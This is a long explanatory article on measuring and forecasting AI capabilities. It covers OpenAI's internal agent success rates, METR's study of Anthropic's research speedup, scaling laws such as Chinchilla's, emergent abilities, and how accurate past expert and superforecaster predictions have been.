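Inferring from o3's test scores that it could take a beginner through this work would have overstated its abilities. But the trial doesn't prove that AI in late 2026 can't do so. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. A determined person with better tools and more than four hours of training might do much better.

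### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's records from 2026 cover newer models and work that its own researchers needed done. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of a model, 35% when launching it, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. It notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot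 of effort to correct.

OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks researchers give the agents, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For example, if agents consistently succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of their work while coding made up the rest, their average success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% without any improvement at either kind of task.

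The success rates could also understate the improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers were giving agents more complex work as the year went on, so the tasks in each length band may have become harder. OpenAI could settle this by running old and new models on the same sample of past tasks.

Other measures of activity are even harder to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI said this coincided with increases in both computing power and use of its agents. Either could have caused the rise in experiments.

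### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these records to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam calculated that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The figure was about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data for a single period when it released Gemini Argon. The task lengths he inferred from benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the figure from its records, and six hours for Google, 41 times longer.

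Those benchmark horizons are extrapolations. METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models, so Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. If the rule is off by one doubling for the newest models, a 33-fold gap could be 16-fold or 66-fold, which is still large.

Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task rather than experts who already know the code. Naam reports estimates that this makes up to a tenfold difference. If the difference were tenfold, the remaining gaps would be about threefold and fourfold. That is at most two doublings, or about seven months of progress at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. But tenfold is the top of the range, and Naam is right that even that would not close the gap.

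Some of the tasks in company records are also impossible, or too vague for anyone to be sure of doing them correctly. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, which have a particularly large effect when the target success rate is high. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, however short the tasks were. If 10% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes partly to allow for such tasks, and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. He doesn't describe Google's figure as adjusted.

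Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. The choice of 80% matters here. The table below fits a curve like METR's to the success rates that OpenAI published for March and October, taking 170 and 340 minutes as the typical lengths of the tasks in the two bands:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
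|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of about one doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Both estimates are rough, especially the 80% one, which requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the two bands. They suggest that OpenAI's agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But impossible tasks could produce the same pattern, because they keep the 80% horizon low however good the agents are.

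Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand to an agent. The company figures are much better evidence of that length. The comparison is a weaker argument against using METR's chart to compare models, or to see how quickly they improve on tasks of the same kind.

### METR's study of Anthropic

While Naam was arguing that progress in real work was slower than the charts implied, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The result surprised some forecasters, including people at METR.

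Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

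METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to METR's list, quoted by the blogger Zvi, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. But METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI, so it had to judge which of several simultaneous changes had caused the improvement. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that judgement from the roughly 100-page report.

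Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk of speeding up other developers is a serious reason to redact if faster progress is dangerous, but it would apply most strongly to the evidence that outsiders most need.

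There is some reason to trust METR's independence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It also published its conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate than METR did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's speedup is not the whole company's. METR's own developer trial had shown how wrong such answers can be, and in May METR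 (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

Counts of code suggest a smaller gain than the polls do. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no longer for the same work. METR's 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, because developers' code was 47% longer for the same work when they used AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 5.4-fold. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

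### Could higher spending explain the acceleration?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Anthropic was also partly catching up with its competitors, which may be easier than advancing the state of the art.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Other kinds of spending could still be the cause, such as spending on data, researchers, or the many small experiments that come before a large training run.

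The two explanations also overlap. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices. An economist can count this as higher spending and METR can count the resulting work as a contribution from AI, and both would be right. They would disagree about what would have happened if Anthropic had spent the same money on something else, and nobody has published evidence on that.

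OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. According to the Russian report on OpenAI's data, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, so heavy use of AI in research does not seem to double a company's pace automatically. Perhaps Anthropic uses its agents better, or started from further behind.

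### How slow agents and fast progress fit together

OpenAI and Google recorded how often agents finished a job alone, while METR, in its study of Anthropic, estimated how quickly models were improving on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which doesn't require an agent to be right 80% of the time.

Suppose that a task takes a researcher $T$ minutes, that an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and that giving it instructions and checking its work takes $c$ minutes. If the researcher does the whole task again after each failure, the average time is

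$$c + (1-p)T.$$

The agent saves time whenever $c$ is less than $pT$. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours alone, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes one hour. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, the average time with the agent would be 199 minutes, longer than the 180 minutes the researcher would need alone. At the October rate of 46%, it would be 157 minutes. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore save time, and a moderate improvement in its success rate can turn a loss of time into a gain.

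The same calculation could help explain why METR found a slowdown in early 2025 and a probable speedup later that year. The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as useful ideas from failed attempts and other work the researcher does while the agent is running. It also leaves out the harm from mistakes the researcher misses.

Naam and METR can therefore both be right. An agent may be dependable only on jobs of a few minutes and still help a company improve its models much faster, particularly on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models have also improved twice as fast at vague, open-ended work, because Anthropic has not published success rates for its own research tasks in as much detail as OpenAI has.

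## Can the abilities of a larger model be predicted before it is trained?

Trends in time horizons and benchmark scores suggest what the best models will be able to do by a certain date, whoever builds them. A company about to spend months training a model needs a forecast for that model, partly so that it can prepare safeguards in time. Researchers try to make such forecasts using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results and calculate what a much larger model should achieve. This works fairly well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for its abilities.

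### A formula for a model's error

During training, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is $-\ln p$. The average error over many tokens is the model's loss, and a lower loss is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights). They found that the loss roughly followed

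$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training data. The constants $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$ set how large these terms are, while the exponents $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the training tokens cuts the third by 18%.

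The table applies the formula to two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary one with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
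| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model a quarter the size of the existing model Gopher would do better if it were trained on more than four times as much text. They trained Chinchilla to check. Training takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text, so the two models needed about the same computing power. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection. It also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues had also adopted a better training algorithm, which may account for part of the improvement.

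Predictions of loss can also go wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from mostly smaller models that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training. In the meantime, developers had built several very large models with too little training data.

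*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula made larger errors as the gap in computing power widened between the models used to fit it and the models it was used to predict. Small models are also unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They could not find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. They warn that small errors still add up when researchers extend the law to much larger models.

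### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of this approach. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a simpler formula, $L = aC^b + c$, where $C$ is computing power, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

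OpenAI also predicted an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI found that

$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) \approx \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are new constants. Suppose that ten times the computing power raises the pass rate on every problem in a group from 10% to 20%. The left side then falls by 30%, and it should fall by another 30% with each further tenfold increase, which gives pass rates of 32% and then 46%.

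For this prediction, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI showed in a graph. It was almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

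The result was impressive, but the method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts. The method therefore could not have predicted an ability that the small models lacked entirely, which is the kind a developer most needs to know about in advance. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training ended but published them with the results, so outsiders can't check whether it made other predictions that failed.

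The same report includes a task on which extending the trend from earlier models would have underestimated GPT-4. In this task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better than all of them.

Even a model that rarely succeeds will probably do so at least once if given enough attempts, which makes weak abilities easier to measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a formula like OpenAI's to the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and treated $k$ as a setting researchers can adjust to make the results more predictable. This method helps when successes are rare, but it can't produce a trend from models that never succeed.

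### Why is loss easier to predict than ability?

Researchers can measure loss on millions of tokens, and the result is meaningful even for a tiny model. A benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and small models may all score no better than chance.

Loss also combines everything a model has learned into one average, which can hide a large change in a single skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and that in these cases a smaller model gives the correct token a probability of 1% and a larger model gives it 90%. The larger model is much better at arithmetic, but its loss is only 0.00045 lower, which is less than a hundredth of the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

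Loss and abilities are still related. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Developers who keep the data fixed can therefore use loss to compare designs, but they can't tell from this which abilities a model will have at a loss that no model has reached yet.

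In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance follows a simple curve as loss falls. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or suddenly improved.

The pattern also changed with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text on which researchers measured the loss even reversed which set of training data seemed to produce better models for a given loss.

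The 39% figure is not an estimate for AI abilities in general, because the 46 tasks were not a random sample and all the results came from existing experiments. Some tasks may also have shown no trend only because the models were too similar. Lourie, Hu and Cho give the example of a reading test on which a trend appeared once the models covered a wider range of losses. They also think better methods might overcome the problem. Still, their results are a good reason to check that a task follows a predictable curve before relying on a forecast for it.

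### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper concludes that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If this is right, a developer could test a series of increasingly large models for a dangerous skill, find nothing, and then discover it in the next one.

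Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, a single wrong token makes it wrong, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time ($0.5^{10}$). At 90% accuracy per token it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 97%, 74% of the time. The first model would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions, so its successors would seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. Someone who had scored the individual tokens would have expected the improvement.

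This explains how a smooth improvement can look like a jump, but users often need the whole answer to be right. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. For these users the jump is real, even if researchers could have predicted it.

A small error in forecasting a model's accuracy per token becomes a large error in forecasting its accuracy on whole answers. If a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per token and the model reaches 97%, the predicted chance of getting every token right in a ten-token answer is 60% instead of 74%. For a 100-token answer, it is 0.6% instead of 4.8%, which is too low by a factor of eight. These figures also assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true, since one wrong step in a calculation usually causes others.

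Some jumps in ability also remain under gradual scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and still found sudden improvements on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into two separate groups. In that case, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that the next run will acquire the ability.

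Small networks also cannot do some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers. A researcher who knows the minimum can predict exactly when the ability will become possible. If a skill like finding security faults in software has such a minimum, nobody knows what it is.

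### Predicting an ability that small models lack

Forecasters can get more information by using models that others have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from about 100 public models. They assumed that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. This let them put all the models on one curve. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-shape, and small models were enough to predict them.

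Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler benchmarks. This could save a developer a lot of expensive testing, but GPT-4 had already been trained. To predict the abilities of a model that hasn't been trained yet, researchers need results from smaller models in the same family, and a family built in a new way has none at first.

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that still performed at chance. They took copies of a model saved at different stages of training and fine-tuned each copy on the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss than ordinary ones, so the ability appeared in weaker models, and more examples strengthened the effect. If $n$ is the number of examples and $L^*$ is the loss at which the ability first appears, the results approximately followed

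$$L^*(n) = k(\log n)^a + c,$$

where $k$, $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks tested, and often much closer. In some cases, it required only models trained with a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appeared. But an error of 0.1 can be large. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with seven billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would need about eight times the computing power to reduce its loss by that much. This comparison is rough because the training data were different, but it suggests the least accurate predictions could miss by more than the fourfold gap in computing power.

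Fine-tuning is one of the few methods that can give warning of an ability when every existing model fails at it. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' internal measures of grokking, it does not require researchers to understand a finished model's mechanism, but they do have to know which ability to look for and have good examples of it. Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that larger models had already shown, so it is not yet clear how well it works on unknown ones.

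### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, with predictions that anyone could check a year later. They compared six methods on past data and chose one with two steps. The first step uses a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. On the past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date.

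They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best available ones:

| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple scaffold | Forecast with the best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.73 | none |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high. That is respectable, given that the best system known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored only 62.2% when Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast. Checking the 54% forecast would require running the models of January 2026 with the same simple scaffold.

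Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. In this case the forecast was too high, possibly because they assumed a perfect score was achievable, when about 16% of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

They also expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, so models reached 90% within that range and at most about six months later than expected. But contamination may have raised their scores, in which case the forecast could be right about the score even though the models' programming ability improved less than the score suggests.

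The range was much wider for RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the expert score around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A forecast that uncertain is unlikely to be wrong, but it is of little use to someone deciding when to introduce a safeguard.

### When training methods change

The formulas of Hoffmann and colleagues and of OpenAI describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Loss at the end of pretraining is therefore a less useful guide to the finished model's abilities than it used to be.

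The computing power a model uses to answer also affects its scores, so a forecast has to specify how much it will use. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the example of mathematics, where models improved suddenly when they began to reason for longer, a change that forecasts based on earlier trends would have missed.

Outsiders also lack the information the formulas require. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, computing power or training data in the report describing its successful predictions. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates largely because developers no longer publish how much computing power they use for most frontier models. A release date is convenient because it reflects every kind of improvement at once, but a company can't use it to predict how its next model will differ from a competitor's released on the same day.

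In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to account for changes in training after pretraining. For each level of pretraining computing power, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, rather than predicting one model's score. Using thousands of models with public weights, they fitted curves to earlier releases and checked them against later ones.

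On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curves were less reliable on tests of instruction following and especially mathematics, where the best scores kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Model size is therefore a poor guide to mathematical ability unless the forecaster also knows how developers will train the model.

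These results are encouraging for subjects in which the curves were stable, but they are not forecasts of larger models. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues compared later models with earlier ones only at levels of computing power that both sets of models covered. They also made the comparisons after the later models were released, whereas Pimpale and colleagues committed to their forecasts in advance.

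For abilities that no current model has, Erdil recommends starting from what the task requires instead of extending a trend. The human brain shows that about $10^{24}$ calculations are enough to learn human-level ability, given a good enough learning algorithm. Developers already use that much computing power, so he asks how much they would need in total to find such an algorithm. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten between what they have used so far (at most about $10^{30}$ calculations) and $10^{45}$, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning and gets 10%, which he considers too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing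 power.

This method has the advantage of not assuming that future systems will resemble current ones. Erdil points out that a 2016 list of what AI could do did not mention programming or answering questions about a text. But the result depends heavily on the assumed upper limit. With a limit of $10^{36}$, the same calculation would give 50% before halving. The method also gives a probability for human-level AI in general, so a company could not use it to decide whether its next model needs stronger protection against misuse by hackers.

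## How accurate have people's forecasts of AI ability been?

Scaling laws and fitted trends only extend what researchers have already measured, and someone has to judge whether those patterns will continue. Many AI forecasts rest almost entirely on such judgement. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts before the results were known, and enough of the questions now have answers to check whether forecasters underestimated or overestimated AI.

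### How to score a forecast

The forecast "AI will soon be good at mathematics" is too vague to score. A much better question is whether an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, as long as the rules for resolving it state in advance what counts and who decides. The forecaster answers with a probability. If the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, the forecaster can give an interval and the probability that it will contain the true value.

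A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10% to an event that happens scores $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. If the event does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while 50% scores 0.25 and 0% scores 0.10. For scale, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that on questions about world events, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, scored 0.101.

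A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Nobody can judge this from a single forecast, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Several forecasts may not help much if the questions are related. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for five benchmarks. If the results are independent, all five will fall outside their intervals only about once in 3,000 times. If one new training method raises all five scores together, all five could miss as often as one time in five. Benchmark results can easily be related in this way, since a single new model may set records on several benchmarks at once.

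### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question had a prize of $5,000. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

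| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected accuracy on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

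The record MATH score came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters were still wrong about how quickly models would improve, but how accurate a forecast looks on a single question can depend heavily on an arbitrary date.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty some forecasters could express, but that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without such limits, and the score that models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

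Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), both results were close to what he expected, with the MATH result (69.6%) at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. When Steinhardt reviewed the reasons he had written down for his forecasts, he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgotten that newer models would learn from more data. He cautioned that his record consisted of only two questions.

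The MATH result also depended on which scores the resolution rule counted. A paper published shortly after the deadline reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. One reader asked why such results should not count, and another replied that the questions assumed no calculator. A forecaster who expected about 84% could therefore have been marked wrong even though AI could reach that score with tools.

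### Superforecasters and AI specialists

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict AI progress and a range of global risks. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. In 2025, the institute reviewed the 38 questions that had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

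| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both scores are very poor, since 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

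The specialists may have done better partly because they learned of new results sooner. Steinhardt notes that in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024, apparently because they had missed the recent jump to 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament but still expected lower scores than the specialists did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, but here the specialists made the larger error. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters may expect less change than specialists do, which would make them more accurate when a technology advances slowly and less accurate when it advances quickly.

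In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. But predicting no change would have been a terrible strategy for the AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend either.

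### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked its readers and others to predict the best AI results by the end of the year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the organisers:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
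| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, 13 too low on OSWorld, seven too high on SWE-bench Verified, and nearly exact on the other two benchmarks. The forecasters' figures for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were close to those from Pimpale and colleagues' formula. The forecasters did better than the formula on RE-Bench, where it had predicted expert-level scores about a year later, but the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

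The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. While people were answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before this announcement and about 10% too high after it. The combined forecast was close to the result partly because these errors cancelled out.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Because OpenAI sometimes raises a rating as a precaution, forecasters had to predict the company's caution as well as its models' abilities.

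Some participants gave 80% intervals for the benchmarks and two other quantities. About 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the true value, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The share ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Because the forecasts were about only seven results, one more surprise like the revenue figure would have lowered the overall share considerably.

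### Later forecasts by expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025, it asked the panel to predict the best score any model would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

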